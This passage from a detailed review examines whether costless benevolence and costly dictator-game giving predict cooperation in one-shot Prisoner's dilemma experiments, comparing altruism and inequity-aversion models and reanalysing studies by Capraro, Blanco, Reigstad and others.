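For the 10-cent game, the right-hand side is 10/25, or 0.4. She therefore needs a guilt of at least 0.4 to cooperate, even if she is certain that the other player will cooperate. She never cooperates if she is certain that he will defect, because she would lose money and fall behind him. If she is unsure what he will do, she needs both enough guilt and enough confidence that he will cooperate. With a guilt of 0.6 and an envy of 0.6, she should cooperate only if she thinks he has at least an 83% chance of cooperating. If her envy is 1 instead, that chance must be at least 87.5%.

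For every combination of guilt and envy that Fehr and Schmidt allow, a player must be more than 70% confident that the other will cooperate before cooperating. They estimate that about 30% of people have a guilt below 0.235, which is too little for them ever to cooperate in this game. At most 70% of players could then cooperate, so everyone who knew these figures should defect. Since many people do cooperate in one-shot games with broadly similar payoffs, they must either overestimate how likely others are to cooperate or have some motive that the model leaves out.

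In *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010) had the same problem with a two-person public-good game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot. They measured envy and guilt in 61 people and calculated that none of them should contribute if they knew how these traits were distributed in the group, but 44 contributed.

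### Where the two models disagree

Up to a change of scale, "own payoff + a × other's payoff" is the Fehr–Schmidt formula with a guilt of a/(1 + a) and an envy of −a/(1 + a). Blanco and colleagues similarly note that the preferences of people who care about total earnings can be written with negative envy. An altruism weight of 2/3 corresponds to a guilt of 0.4, the minimum needed in the 10-cent game to cooperate with someone who is certain to cooperate. A weight of 1 corresponds to a guilt of 1/2, the cutoff for giving in a dictator game.

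So the models are alike for a person who has more than the other, but differ for a person who has less. An altruist is glad when someone richer gains, while an inequity-averse person is sorry or, at best, indifferent. The table shows what each model implies for the tasks.

| Task | With a positive altruism weight | With inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|
| BT game, L = 10 cents and H = $1 | Sets the limit at $1 | Sets the limit at 10 cents, or 20 at most |
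| BT game, L = H = 10 cents | Sets the limit at 10 cents | Sets the limit at 10 cents |
| Dictator game | Gives everything if a is above 1, otherwise nothing | Gives half if g is above 1/2, otherwise nothing |
| 10-cent Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates if a is at least 2/3, whatever she believes | Cooperates only with enough guilt and more than 70% confidence |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a known defector | Cooperates if a is high enough | Never cooperates |

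Both models predict that people will choose the highest limit in the 10-cent BT game, so a correlation between that limit and cooperation could come from either motive. In the $1 version, only altruists and people who don't care either way should choose the full dollar.

If we treat a dictator's even split as a sign of a weight above 1, it contradicts her choice to defect in the 10-cent game. But if she is inequity averse, she may split the money evenly and still defect because she doubts that the other player will cooperate. Inequity aversion therefore allows a weaker link between dictator giving and cooperation, and that link should be strongest among people who trust the other player to cooperate.

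Blanco and colleagues also used a Prisoner's dilemma in which the second player could respond to the first player's move, with payoffs of £17, £14, £10 and £7. Cooperating always costs the second player £3 and raises the first player's earnings by £7. An altruist who puts a weight above 3/7, or about 0.43, on the other player's earnings should therefore cooperate whatever the first player did. An inequity-averse person should return cooperation if her guilt is above 0.3, and should never cooperate after a defection. Of the 61 participants, 23 cooperated after a cooperative first move and four after a defection.

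This result is strong evidence against a fixed altruism weight, but the high limits in the BT game are equally strong evidence against inequity aversion. People may be happy to let a stranger get ahead when it costs them nothing and he has done nothing to them, but much less happy to pay for it when he has just refused to cooperate. Neither model allows for this, because in both only the final payoffs matter. People also differ. Most students in Kerschbamer's test leaned towards helping a stranger, even one who was ahead, but a minority leaned towards reducing inequality.

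### When beliefs support each other

The cutoff formula takes a player's belief q as given. But if players have accurate beliefs, q has to equal the share of people who cooperate, and that share may depend on q. Hashidate shows that when K is negative, the same people playing the same game can then end up either all cooperating or all defecting.

His example uses payoffs of 2 for T, 1 for R, 0 for P and −2 for S, so K is −1. Each player knows her own altruism weight but not the other player's. Both know that weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1.

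If everyone expects defection, the cutoff is 1. Nobody's weight is above 1, so everyone defects, as expected. If everyone expects cooperation, the cutoff falls to 1/3. Everyone's weight is at least 1/3, so everyone cooperates, as expected. Game theorists call each outcome an equilibrium because everyone's belief is accurate and nobody would do better by changing her choice.

Full defection is the less robust of the two outcomes, because it would last only if players were certain that everyone else would defect. If they expect even 10% of others to cooperate, the cutoff drops to about 0.90, and 14% of players have a high enough weight to cooperate. If they then expected 14%, about 20% would cooperate, and the share would keep rising. But players in a one-shot game can't see the results and adjust, so they may not reach either equilibrium.

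Hashidate's example also has nobody who always defects or always cooperates, because every weight lies between the two extreme cutoffs. Suppose instead that 30% of people have weights below 1/3, 20% have weights above 1, and the other half are spread evenly in between. Then the only belief that proves correct is that 50% will cooperate. So a negative K allows two equilibria but doesn't guarantee them.

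Multiple equilibria can still exist in a mixed population if many people have similar weights. Suppose that 20% of people have weights below 1/3, 60% have a weight of exactly 0.6, and 20% have weights above 1. If everyone expects 20% to cooperate, the cutoff is about 0.82 and only the top 20% cooperate. If everyone expects 80% to cooperate, the cutoff is about 0.43, so the middle group cooperates too, making 80% in total.

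Suppose these people also play a dictator game, and only the most altruistic 20% give. If everyone expects little cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the givers and the cooperators are the same people, and the correlation between giving and cooperating is 1. If everyone expects a lot, all the givers still cooperate, but so do three-quarters of the others, and the correlation drops to 0.25 even though nobody's altruism has changed. A researcher therefore couldn't know how well dictator giving would predict cooperation without asking people what they expected.

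To test whether this happens in practice, Hashidate suggests comparing separate groups playing the same game. If beliefs support each other, some groups should cooperate a lot and others very little, with few in between. He also suggests measuring people's altruism and their confidence in their beliefs about the other player. Among equally altruistic people, he expects the less confident to cooperate less, because doubt makes them pessimistic. But by the cutoff formula, pessimism discourages an altruist only when K is negative, and makes her more willing to cooperate when K is positive.

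In the 10-cent game, Hashidate's formula doesn't support his conclusion that beliefs matter more than altruism. K is zero in this game, so an altruist's belief doesn't affect her choice. Full cooperation and full defection can therefore both be equilibria for the same set of weights only if everyone's weight is exactly 2/3. Inequity aversion can still produce both equilibria. For example, if everyone's guilt and envy parameters are 0.6, they should all cooperate when they expect cooperation and all defect when they expect defection. Whether beliefs matter in this game therefore depends on why people are generous, which we can't determine from a single costless gift.

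## What did the first benevolence and cooperation experiment find?

In the second of their three studies, Capraro and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers play the BT game and then a Prisoner's dilemma, once each. Some played the BT game as Player 1, who sets the most that a stranger can earn, and others as Player 2, who guesses that limit. The highest limit Player 1 could set, H, was 10 cents in some groups and $1 in others. The two roles and two values of H made four treatments, T1 to T4. In total, 385 Americans completed the study, about 96 in each treatment.

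Capraro and colleagues didn't tell participants the result of the BT game before they played the Prisoner's dilemma, because receiving or missing a gift might have made them cooperate more or less. They also excluded anyone who misunderstood either game, so confusion about the payoffs is unlikely to explain much of the cooperation.

The participants in Study 1 were probably the same people as in Study 2. Capraro and colleagues count seven experiments in the whole paper, and these four treatments and the three in the later priming study already account for all seven. Study 1 had 522 participants across both roles and both versions of the BT game. If the 385 people in Study 2 were those who finished the Prisoner's dilemma, then 137 (26%) got a question about the dilemma wrong or left early. The overlap isn't certain, because the appendix also refers to eight treatments while listing only four.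 If the participants were the same, the choices in Study 1 are a fair guide to how generous the participants in Study 2 were.

### How strong was the association?

Capraro and colleagues used logistic regression, which fits this equation:

log odds of cooperating = constant + coefficient × choice in the BT game

A positive coefficient means people who chose higher numbers in the BT game were more likely to cooperate. The last column of the table shows the odds of cooperating at the highest choice divided by the odds at the lowest.

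| Treatment | Role in the BT game | H | Coefficient | p-value | Odds ratio, lowest to highest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Player 1 (sets the limit) | 10 cents | 0.175 | 0.054 | 5.8 |
| T2 | Player 1 (sets the limit) | $1 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 7.4 |
| T3 | Player 2 (guesses the limit) | 10 cents | 0.167 | 0.016 | 5.3 |
| T4 | Player 2 (guesses the limit) | $1 | −0.001 | 0.887 | 0.9 |

The paper gives the coefficients without a unit, so these odds ratios assume a unit of one cent. In T2, raising the limit from 0 to 100 cents adds 100 × 0.02, or 2, to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. In T1, raising it from 0 to 10 cents adds 1.75 and multiplies the odds by about 5.8.

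The p-values support this assumption. If 0.02 were instead the effect of a ten-cent step, the odds ratio over the whole range would be only 1.2, and 96 people would be far too few to detect such a small effect at p = 0.019.

The odds ratios are very imprecise, so the association could be modest or very large. Part of the imprecision comes from rounding. A coefficient printed as 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, which would put the odds ratio in T2 between 4.5 and 12. Sampling error matters more. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the p-value, which is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is about 1.4 to 39 for T2 and 0.97 to 34 for T1.

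Chance alone is still a poor explanation for the T1 and T2 results together. Both coefficients are positive, and combining their p-values by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling separate tests, gives a p-value of about 0.008. People who set higher limits were probably more likely to cooperate.

The results for Player 2, whose guess is meant to measure trust rather than generosity, are harder to interpret. Trusting people cooperated more when H was 10 cents, but there was no sign of this when H was $1. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and it may be due to chance. With so few people in each group, the $1 result is compatible with a moderate link between trust and cooperation, either positive or negative.

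### From odds to probabilities

To turn an odds ratio into probabilities, we need the cooperation rate of at least one group, and the paper doesn't give any for Study 2. Experiments on Mechanical Turk suggest two plausible values. Average cooperation was just under 50% in the 31 studies that Capraro pooled, which probably include this one. Capraro and Marcelletti found that only 33% of 81 people cooperated in a game where giving away 20 cents brought the other player 40.

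The table treats each of these values as the cooperation rate among people who set the limit at the full dollar, and applies the T2 coefficient to it.

| Limit set for the stranger | Predicted cooperation if 50% cooperate at $1 | Predicted cooperation if 33% cooperate at $1 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 33% |
| 80 cents | 40% | 25% |
| 60 cents | 31% | 18% |
| 40 cents | 23% | 13% |
| 0 | 12% | 6% |

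Taking the higher value, someone who lets a stranger earn up to a dollar has a 50% chance of cooperating, compared with 12% for someone who lets the stranger earn nothing. That's a big gap, but the first choice was very common, while only 7% of people in Study 1 made the second. The predicted differences among everyone else are mostly smaller.

The predictions in the middle of the table also depend on the shape of the equation. Logistic regression assumes that each extra cent changes the log odds by the same amount. The true relation might be a steady rise or a single jump between people who give nothing and everyone else.

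### A handful of people could produce the result

If the participants in T2 were like those in Study 1, about seven of the 96 set the limit at 0 and another two set it at 10 cents. These few people would strongly influence the estimated slope because their choices are so far from everyone else's.

An invented example shows how much the people who set the limit at 0 can affect the result. Suppose 8 people set the limit at 0, 30 set it at 70 cents and 58 set it at $1. None of the 8 cooperates, but half of each of the other two groups do. Among the 88 people who gave something, the size of the limit is therefore unrelated to cooperation. A logistic regression on all 96 people still gives a coefficient of 0.021 and a p-value of about 0.03, very close to the published result. If two of the 8 had cooperated, the coefficient would drop to 0.009 and the p-value would rise to about 0.25.

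The real data may differ from the invented example. Capraro and colleagues report that cooperators set higher limits than defectors on average, but that is also true in the example, where the averages are 90 cents and 76 cents. A count of cooperators and defectors at each limit would show whether the real data differ.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a jump. A choice that costs the giver nothing should mainly separate people with a negative altruism weight, who should never cooperate, from everyone else. The finding would then be that people who refuse a stranger a free gift rarely cooperate. That would be a real result, but it would concern a small minority and wouldn't tell us much about the generous majority.

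Capraro and colleagues warn against concluding that defectors are never benevolent. The defectors in their study were less generous than the cooperators, but far more generous than models of inequity aversion predict. They conclude that benevolence is much more widespread than cooperation.

Arithmetic leads to the same conclusion. If 90% of people are benevolent, as in Study 1, and half of all people cooperate, at least 40% of people are benevolent but defect.

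### Was it benevolence that predicted cooperation?

Nobody in T1 could let the stranger get ahead, so only T2 can test whether people who are benevolent in the narrow sense cooperate more. The direct evidence for this claim is a single coefficient, estimated from about 96 people.

T1 still provides evidence about what explains that coefficient. The odds ratio was about as high when the stranger could only catch up as when he could get far ahead. The estimates are too rough to compare properly, but they give no reason to think that letting someone get ahead is what matters. Willingness to let a stranger have something rather than nothing could explain both results.

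T2 can't distinguish benevolent people from those who want equal payoffs either, because hardly anyone seems to have wanted equal payoffs enough to choose 10 cents. In Study 1, only three of 123 people chose it. If the share was similar in T2, the comparison is almost entirely between people who gave a lot and people who gave nothing.

Being kind also cost different amounts in the two games. Participants could set a high limit for free, but cooperating in the Prisoner's dilemma cost them money, so an altruist would cooperate only if they valued the other player's payoff at least 2/3 as much as their own. The 25-cent benefit given in the paper's main text makes cooperation look more worthwhile than it was, but this doesn't bias the comparison between generous and ungenerous participants, since they all played the same Prisoner's dilemma.

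There is some reason to doubt that people who give for free also give at a cost. *Costless and Costly Prosociality* (Ferguson, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) gave two tasks to 733 people, mostly Australian students and American Mechanical Turk workers. In the free task, participants kept 5 units of money and chose how much another person would receive, from 0 to 10 units. This is close to Player 1's choice in the BT game, but without the guess. In the other task, a dictator game, they divided 10 units between themselves and the other person.

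The correlation between the two gifts was −0.11, so people who gave more when giving was free tended to give slightly less when it cost them something. Part of this correlation comes from combining groups that played for real money with groups that played for imaginary money. The real-money groups gave more when giving was free and less when it was costly. Once Ferguson and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, the relation was close to zero.

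Costless and costly generosity weren't completely separate. Ferguson and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.26 between them when they combined the games with questions about organ donation, charity and volunteering. No one in their study played a Prisoner's dilemma, so their results don't contradict the 2014 finding. But the results make it harder to explain that finding by a general kindness that shows up equally in costless and costly choices.

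### Has anyone repeated it?

Nobody appears to have repeated Study 2 or reanalysed its data since PLOS ONE published the paper in August 2014. RePEc, a catalogue of economics research, lists later works that cite Capraro and colleagues, but none of the titles indicates a replication or reanalysis of this experiment. The only title that mentions a replication is about priming people to cooperate or compete. There also seems to be no study in which the same people played the Benevolence game and then a Prisoner's dilemma.

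Capraro and Marcelletti came close to testing whether benevolence predicts cooperation, because they used both games, but they studied the recipients of a kind act. In their experiment, 76 people received 20 cents through a stranger's choice in the Benevolence game and then played a Prisoner's dilemma with someone else. Of these, 25% cooperated, compared with 33% of those whose money came from the experimenters, and the difference was not significant. The people who had made the kind choices didn't play the Prisoner's dilemma, so the experiment can't show whether they would have cooperated.

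The closest follow-up, *Do the Right Thing* (Capraro and Rand, 2018), paired a Prisoner's dilemma with a choice between two ways of paying three people. One option gave everyone 13 cents, and the other gave the chooser 15 cents, a second person 23 and a third 13. The second option leaves another person well ahead of the chooser, as a high limit does in the BT game, but it also pays the chooser 2 cents more.

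Capraro and Rand varied which option they called "nice". For 248 people, it was the unequal option, which raised the total payoff. Only about 14 of them (5.6%) turned it down. Cooperation was 36.3% among those who chose it and 14.5% among those who didn't. This looks like the 2014 result, but the comparison again depends on very few people (p = 0.09).

For another 250 people, the nice choice was to give up 2 cents and restore equality. Of those who did, 49.1% cooperated, compared with 22.7% of those who left the second person ahead (p < 0.001). So those who left the second person ahead were now the less cooperative group, although the payoffs were the same.

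Neither a fixed preference for raising other people's payoffs nor a fixed dislike of inequality can easily explain this reversal. Capraro and Rand conclude that many cooperators want to do whatever seems morally right. They found a similar reversal among 379 people who played a dictator game instead of the Prisoner's dilemma. The recipient in a dictator game makes no choice, so expectations about the recipient's behavior can't explain that reversal.

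They also asked 369 other people what the right choice was in each game. In the Prisoner's dilemma, 81% chose cooperation. In the three-person game, 86% chose the unequal option when the instructions called it nice, and 77% chose the equal option when the instructions called that one nice.

The BT game didn't describe any option as nice, so these results don't show that the same motive was at work in 2014. But Capraro and colleagues had already suggested that their participants might be following a social norm or trying to maximize the total payoff. The reversal counts against the payoff explanation, at least as a complete account, because someone who only wanted the largest total would choose the unequal option whatever its name. It fits the social norm explanation better. Someone who wants to do the right thing might set a high limit for a stranger just after answering a question about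 which choice would help him most, and then cooperate because that seems right too.

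## Does giving at a real cost predict cooperation?

Giving in a dictator game costs money, as cooperating does, so it should predict cooperation better than a choice in the BT game that costs nothing. But estimates of the correlation range from almost zero to more than 0.5. This range is too wide to be due to chance, and part of it probably comes from differences in how researchers measured giving and cooperation.

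### Two decisions in one sitting

The highest estimate comes from *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Capraro, Jordan and Rand, 2014). In this study, 308 American Mechanical Turk workers played a Prisoner's dilemma in which each player had 10 cents and chose how much to transfer to the other. The researchers multiplied the transfer by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10, which they chose at random for each player. Without learning the result, participants then received another 10 cents and played a dictator game, choosing how much to give a different stranger, who gained one cent for each cent given. Another 140 people could not take part because they answered a question about the rules wrongly.

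In the Prisoner's dilemma, each cent a player gives up brings the other player 2 to 10 cents, whatever the other player does. The altruism cutoff is therefore 1/2 at the lowest multiplier and 1/10 at the highest, compared with 1 in the dictator game. If a fixed altruism weight explains both choices, everyone who gives in the dictator game should also cooperate, but many cooperators should keep their money as dictators.

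A fixed weight also implies that people will transfer either everything or nothing. Most did, with 52.3% transferring all 10 cents and 22.4% transferring nothing. But 19.2% transferred exactly half, and 6.2% chose some other amount.

At higher multipliers, fewer people transferred nothing and more transferred everything, as the cutoff predicts. By the fitted equations, raising the multiplier from 2 to 10 cuts the odds of transferring nothing by about 65% and more than doubles the odds of transferring everything. But the average transfer rises by only about 2 cents, even though each cent becomes five times as valuable. The share transferring half didn't change significantly.

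An even split makes sense in a dictator game, where it leaves both people with 5 cents. In the Prisoner's dilemma, transferring half doesn't equalise payoffs by itself, because at a multiplier of 4 the other player receives 20 cents for the 5 transferred, and the final payoffs also depend on what that player does. Capraro and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices. Of those who transferred half, 24% said it was fair, 22% were unsure what the other player would do and hedged, 16% described a compromise between generosity and self-interest, and 15% expected the other player to transfer half too. The researchers concluded that many people care about others but apply a rule of thumb instead of working out the payoffs.

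People who transferred more in the Prisoner's dilemma also gave more as dictators (correlation 0.561, p < 0.001). Each extra cent transferred went with about half a cent more in the dictator game. As a fixed weight on the other player's payoff predicts, almost everyone who gave as a dictator had also cooperated, but cooperators often gave nothing as dictators.

Almost every giver cooperated, but this is less striking given that 78% of all participants transferred something. Suppose that half of the 308 participants gave in the dictator game and that all 154 of them cooperated. The 69 people who transferred nothing would then all be among the 154 who kept their money, and the other 85 keepers would have cooperated. Knowing that someone gave would raise the chance that she cooperated from 78% to 100%, while knowing that she kept the money would lower it to 55%, which is close to even.

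In this invented case, the correlation between the two yes-or-no choices is 0.54, even though every giver cooperates. It can't reach 1 unless the same number of people give as cooperate. So giving can reliably predict cooperation even when the correlation is moderate, and a researcher who published only the coefficient would leave out the most informative part of the result.

If people give mainly because they dislike inequality, it is harder to explain why so few givers defect. Some of them should doubt that the other player will cooperate and therefore transfer nothing in the Prisoner's dilemma. Capraro and colleagues suggest that whatever makes people give as dictators also leads them to cooperate in the Prisoner's dilemma, where they have further reasons to do so, such as wanting to raise the total payoff or to respond to what the other player might do.

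Another possibility is that some participants repeated their first answer, because the two decisions were nearly the same (how much of 10 cents to hand over) and came within a few minutes of each other. Capraro and colleagues mention that one decision can influence the next.

### A much weaker correlation in the laboratory

Blanco and colleagues used tasks that looked less alike. Their participants were 72 non-economics students at Royal Holloway, University of London. Each played an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a sequential Prisoner's dilemma and a two-person public-good game. They learned no results until the end, when the researchers paid them for one game chosen at random.

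Each student made 21 choices in the dictator game. One option was always £20 for the student and nothing for a stranger. The other gave both people the same amount, which ranged from nothing to £20 each. The lowest equal payoff a student accepted shows how much she would give up for equality. The average was £11, which meant giving up £9 so that the stranger could have £11. The researchers excluded eleven students who switched back and forth between the options in this game or in the ultimatum game, and analysed the other 61.

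In the public-good game, both players had £10 and simultaneously chose how much to contribute. Each pound contributed paid 70 pence to each player, so it cost the contributor 30 pence. If both contributed everything, each ended up with £14, and if neither contributed, each kept £10. If one contributed everything and the other nothing, the contributor ended up with £7 and the other player with £17. These are the same payoffs as in the sequential Prisoner's dilemma, but the students could also choose amounts in between, as the online workers could. The game differs from the online one mainly in its name, its stakes and its rate of return, which is about 2.3 (70/30), between the online multipliers of 2 and 3.

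The correlation between what students would pay for equality and what they contributed was 0.13 and not significant. The correlation with the first move in the sequential Prisoner's dilemma was 0.04. Only the second move, made in reply to a cooperative first move, correlated clearly with the dictator choices (0.34, p = 0.007).

The altruism cutoff for contributing is about 0.43, the same as for the second move in the sequential game. Someone who puts exactly that weight on the stranger's payoff would switch to equal payoffs at £14 in the dictator game, because £14 for herself plus 0.43 times £14 for the stranger is worth about £20 to her. The table divides the students at £14.

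| | Accepted £14 each or less (41 students) | Held out for more, or never accepted (20 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed something | 31 (76%) | 13 (65%) |
| Contributed at least half | 26 (63%) | 10 (50%) |
| Returned a cooperative first move | 19 (46%) | 4 (20%) |

If each student's weight were fixed, everyone in the left column would contribute and nobody in the right column would. Ten students on the left contributed nothing and 13 on the right contributed something, so 23 of the 61 did the opposite of what their dictator choices implied. The ten were willing to pay to help a stranger in the dictator game but not in the other game, at a price they had already accepted, which was very rare online. Inequity aversion could explain their choices, because an inequity-averse student who expects the other player to contribute nothing has no reason to contribute.

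Capraro and colleagues gave two reasons to discount this result. Their own study had 308 participants, about five times the smaller study's 61 (they wrote "an order of magnitude" more), so the smaller study may have missed a real correlation. They also suspected that making 21 very similar choices in a row had led students to answer for the sake of consistency, which could have hidden the correlation.

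Sample size explains only part of the difference, so something about the tasks or the people must have differed as well. With 61 people, the laboratory study's correlation of 0.13 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.37. For the online study, the range is roughly 0.48 to 0.63. The laboratory result could reflect a modest positive correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with one as strong as 0.56.

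The correlation of 0.34 weakens the objection to the dictator task, because choices that were mostly noise wouldn't have predicted the second move either. The second move is also similar to a dictator choice. The other player has already cooperated, so the student chooses either £17 for herself and £7 for him, or £14 each. Even these two unilateral choices about real money, made by the same person within an hour, were only moderately related. It would be surprising if giving had predicted contributions much better, because a contributor also has to guess what the other player will do.

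Cooperative choices predicted each other better. Contributions correlated at 0.41 with returning cooperation in the sequential game, and the first and second moves in that game correlated at 0.43. Blanco and colleagues think that people who would return cooperation expect others to do the same, which a dictator game can't measure.

### Months between the games

In *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?*, Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues (2013) observed the same people in two Prisoner's dilemmas, a dictator game, a trust game and a faith game, in which a person relies on a stranger's generosity. They left several months between any two games and still found "strong consistency" in what people did. If people were merely repeating an answer from a few minutes earlier, the correlation should have disappeared over those months.

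A later study by some of the same researchers gives an idea of how strong such consistency can be. In *Prosocial Behavior Increases with Age across Five Economic Games*, Matsumoto, Yamagishi and colleagues (2016) studied 408 residents of suburban Tokyo aged 20 to 59. In the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma, each person had 1,000 yen and could transfer any part of it in steps of 100, and the researchers doubled the transfer. A few months earlier, participants had played a dictator game with 1,000 yen, followed by six more rounds with different sums and recipients. The other games were a series of Prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners, a public-good game for a large group, and a trust game in which participants decided how much money to return.

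The researchers combined the five scores and report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85. Alpha measures how well several scores agree. For five scores that count equally, it is related to r, the average correlation between two of them, by

alpha = 5r / (1 + 4r)

An alpha of 0.85 therefore implies an average correlation of about 0.53 across the ten pairs of games. People played only one of those pairs in the same round of the project, so repeating a recent answer can't account for an average that high. However, the correlation between the dictator game and the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma could be higher or lower than the average.

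Two features of the project make a high figure more likely. Several scores were averages over many decisions, which evens out moods, slips and misreadings. The sample also included only the 408 people, of the 564 who began, who played all five games, and they may have been more careful than those who dropped out.

Averaging matters because one decision is a poor measure of how a person usually behaves. Someone who would cooperate on seven days out of ten has a 30% chance of being recorded as a defector in a single game, and such errors pull the correlation towards zero.

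### The "cooperative phenotype"

Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand proposed in 2014 that willingness to pay to benefit others is a stable trait, which they called the cooperative phenotype. They had American Mechanical Turk workers play several games and found that generosity in the dictator game correlated with contributions in a four-person public-good game and with behaviour in a trust game. They didn't pair the dictator game with a plain one-shot Prisoner's dilemma, though their public-good game poses the same kind of conflict with more players.

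Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, looked for the same pattern among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. In their American sample of 582, the correlation between dictator giving and public-good contributions was 0.31, which they describe as similar to what Peysakhovich and his colleagues found. The correlation was 0.12 among 199 Swedes, 0.13 among 320 Austrians, and 0.21 for all three countries combined.

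Only the Norwegians played a one-shot Prisoner's dilemma. They belonged to a panel drawn at random from the national population register, so they represent the population far better than students or online workers would. Two cooperators received 800 kroner each, and two defectors 400 each. If only one player cooperated, the defector received 1,200 and the cooperator nothing. Cooperating therefore cost a player 400 kroner and gave the other 800, whatever the other did, so the altruism cutoff was 1/2. Anyone with a fixed weight high enough to give in a dictator game should have cooperated.

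Yet the correlation between the two choices was only 0.045 among the 915 people who made both, and it was not significant. A sample this large makes a true correlation much above 0.11 unlikely under these conditions. This is the most direct test of the question in a general population.

The two games were about four months apart. The Norwegians also played a second dictator game in the same survey round as the Prisoner's dilemma, and the correlation between giving in that game and cooperation was 0.119 among 1,026 people. This is statistically significant but small, and people also had a selfish reason to give. The researchers drew three people at random, and the one who had shared least could lose money if others had chosen to punish.

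Reigstad and colleagues summarise their results more favourably. They write that cooperative behaviour is stable across settings and over time, based partly on a comparison of three groups. People who had given nothing in both the first dictator game and the public-good game later scored about 30% on a combined measure of cooperation, compared with about 50% for those who had given part of their money and about 60% for those who had given all of it. However, the later measure averaged the Prisoner's dilemma with the second dictator game, so some of the stability comes from people who gave in one dictator game also giving in the other.

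Even giving in the two Norwegian dictator games was only weakly correlated (0.25). If people's giving in December only weakly predicts their giving in April, we can't expect it to strongly predict their cooperation in April. The low figure for the Prisoner's dilemma may therefore reflect poor measurement as well as a weak relation.

One likely reason for the poor measurement is that very few choices had consequences. The researchers paid out the first dictator game for one pair among more than 5,000 people, and the Prisoner's dilemma for eight people among 1,079. The sums were larger than in most online experiments, but almost everyone could expect to receive nothing, so their generosity was nearly hypothetical. The Norwegians also made a yes-or-no choice in the Prisoner's dilemma, while the American workers and the Tokyo residents could transfer part of their money. That difference matters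 less, because reducing a graded scale to two halves typically lowers a correlation by about a fifth, which would reduce 0.56 to 0.45, not to 0.05.

Claessens, Sibley and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology*, had 991 New Zealanders play eight one-shot games in a single session and paid them for every game. The average bonus was about 25 New Zealand dollars. Most correlations between cooperative choices, including dictator giving, trust and contributions to a public good, were between 0.08 and 0.29, so real stakes and a single session did not restore a correlation near 0.56. The only Prisoner's dilemma was the opening stage of a punishment game, and the researchers analysed the punishments, not the opening choices.

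In *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* (2023), the same people made decisions in ten situations covering generosity, trust, free riding and other aspects of cooperation, and these decisions were also correlated with each other. A general tendency to be generous or selfish probably exists, but it accounts for a fairly small part of what a person does in any one game. A correlation of 0.29 means that two choices share about 8% of their variation.

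### Social value orientation and personality

Psychologists have run many more studies with a test of social value orientation instead of the dictator game. Matsumoto and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) by Daniel Balliet, Craig Parks and Jeff Joireman (2009) for a correlation of about 0.3 between this orientation and cooperation in the Prisoner's dilemma. Its title refers to social dilemmas in general, so the figure isn't specific to one-shot Prisoner's dilemmas.

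A correlation of 0.3 is useful but not strong. If half of a group counts as prosocial and half of the group cooperates, a correlation of 0.3 means that 65% of the prosocial half cooperates, compared with 35% of the rest. With a correlation of 0.05, close to the Norwegian result, the figures would be about 52% and 48%.

Matsumoto and colleagues gave participants in Tokyo three tests of social value orientation and compared the scores with their average behaviour across five games. The correlation was 0.66 for the slider, 0.43 for the triple-dominance measure and 0.39 for the ring measure. Two of the games were Prisoner's dilemmas, but another was the dictator game, which raises the slider's correlation because the two are so similar. Averaging across games also raises the correlation. Given how strongly the five games correlated with one another, 0.66 with their average corresponds to about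 0.52 with a single game.

That is still well above 0.3, even though the tests involved only imaginary rewards. People who gave away imaginary money also tended to give away real money in games they played at other times. Hypothetical choices may therefore be informative if the test asks for several of them and the participants take them seriously. But the gap between the slider and the other two tests shows that the result depends heavily on which test is used, even with the same people and games.

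Broader personality traits do slightly worse. Claessens and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of personality and prosocial behaviour, covering many kinds of economic game, in which correlations between such traits and behaviour in the games range from 0.00 to 0.26. What someone will give up for a stranger thus seems to predict cooperation somewhat better than how she describes herself, although the best personality measures come close.

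### When cooperation pays

A selfish person may cooperate in a repeated game to keep the other player cooperating, so generosity should matter less there than in a one-shot game.

Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, tested this with students in the Boston area. After each round there was a 7/8 chance that the same two players would play another, and the computer reversed one decision in eight at random. Cooperating cost 2 units of money and brought the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the group. Two players who care only about money can sustain cooperation in equilibrium at 4 units or more, but at 3 units each should always defect. The students played a series of these games and then divided $6 with a stranger whom the researchers would recruit later. Of the students, 45% gave something.

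At 3 units, a student's altruism cutoff for a single round is 2/3. In this group, students who gave something as dictators cooperated in about 40% of rounds, compared with 24% for those who gave nothing, according to the fitted model (p = 0.045, 72 students). In the groups where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the estimates were about 59% and 55%, and the difference was not significant (168 students).

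The students' strategies showed the same contrast. When cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, students who gave nothing were more likely to defect in every round (p = 0.016). When it could be, they were if anything less likely to defect in every round (p = 0.059), presumably because they saw that constant defection would cost them money.

The evidence for this boundary is weaker than the summary by Dreber and colleagues suggests. A significant result in one set of groups and an insignificant result in another don't show that the two differ. When the researchers tested the difference directly, it was significant only after they adjusted for age, gender, field of study and other characteristics (p = 0.019). The result at 3 units weakened when they used the amount given instead of whether a student gave at all (p = 0.086). For cooperation in the first round, that result was not significant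 without the adjustments.

The idea behind the boundary is still sound, and it affects which studies count as evidence. A study of repeated games could find no relation between giving and cooperating simply because selfish players had good reason to cooperate, so its result wouldn't count against a relation in one-shot games.

### How large is the correlation?

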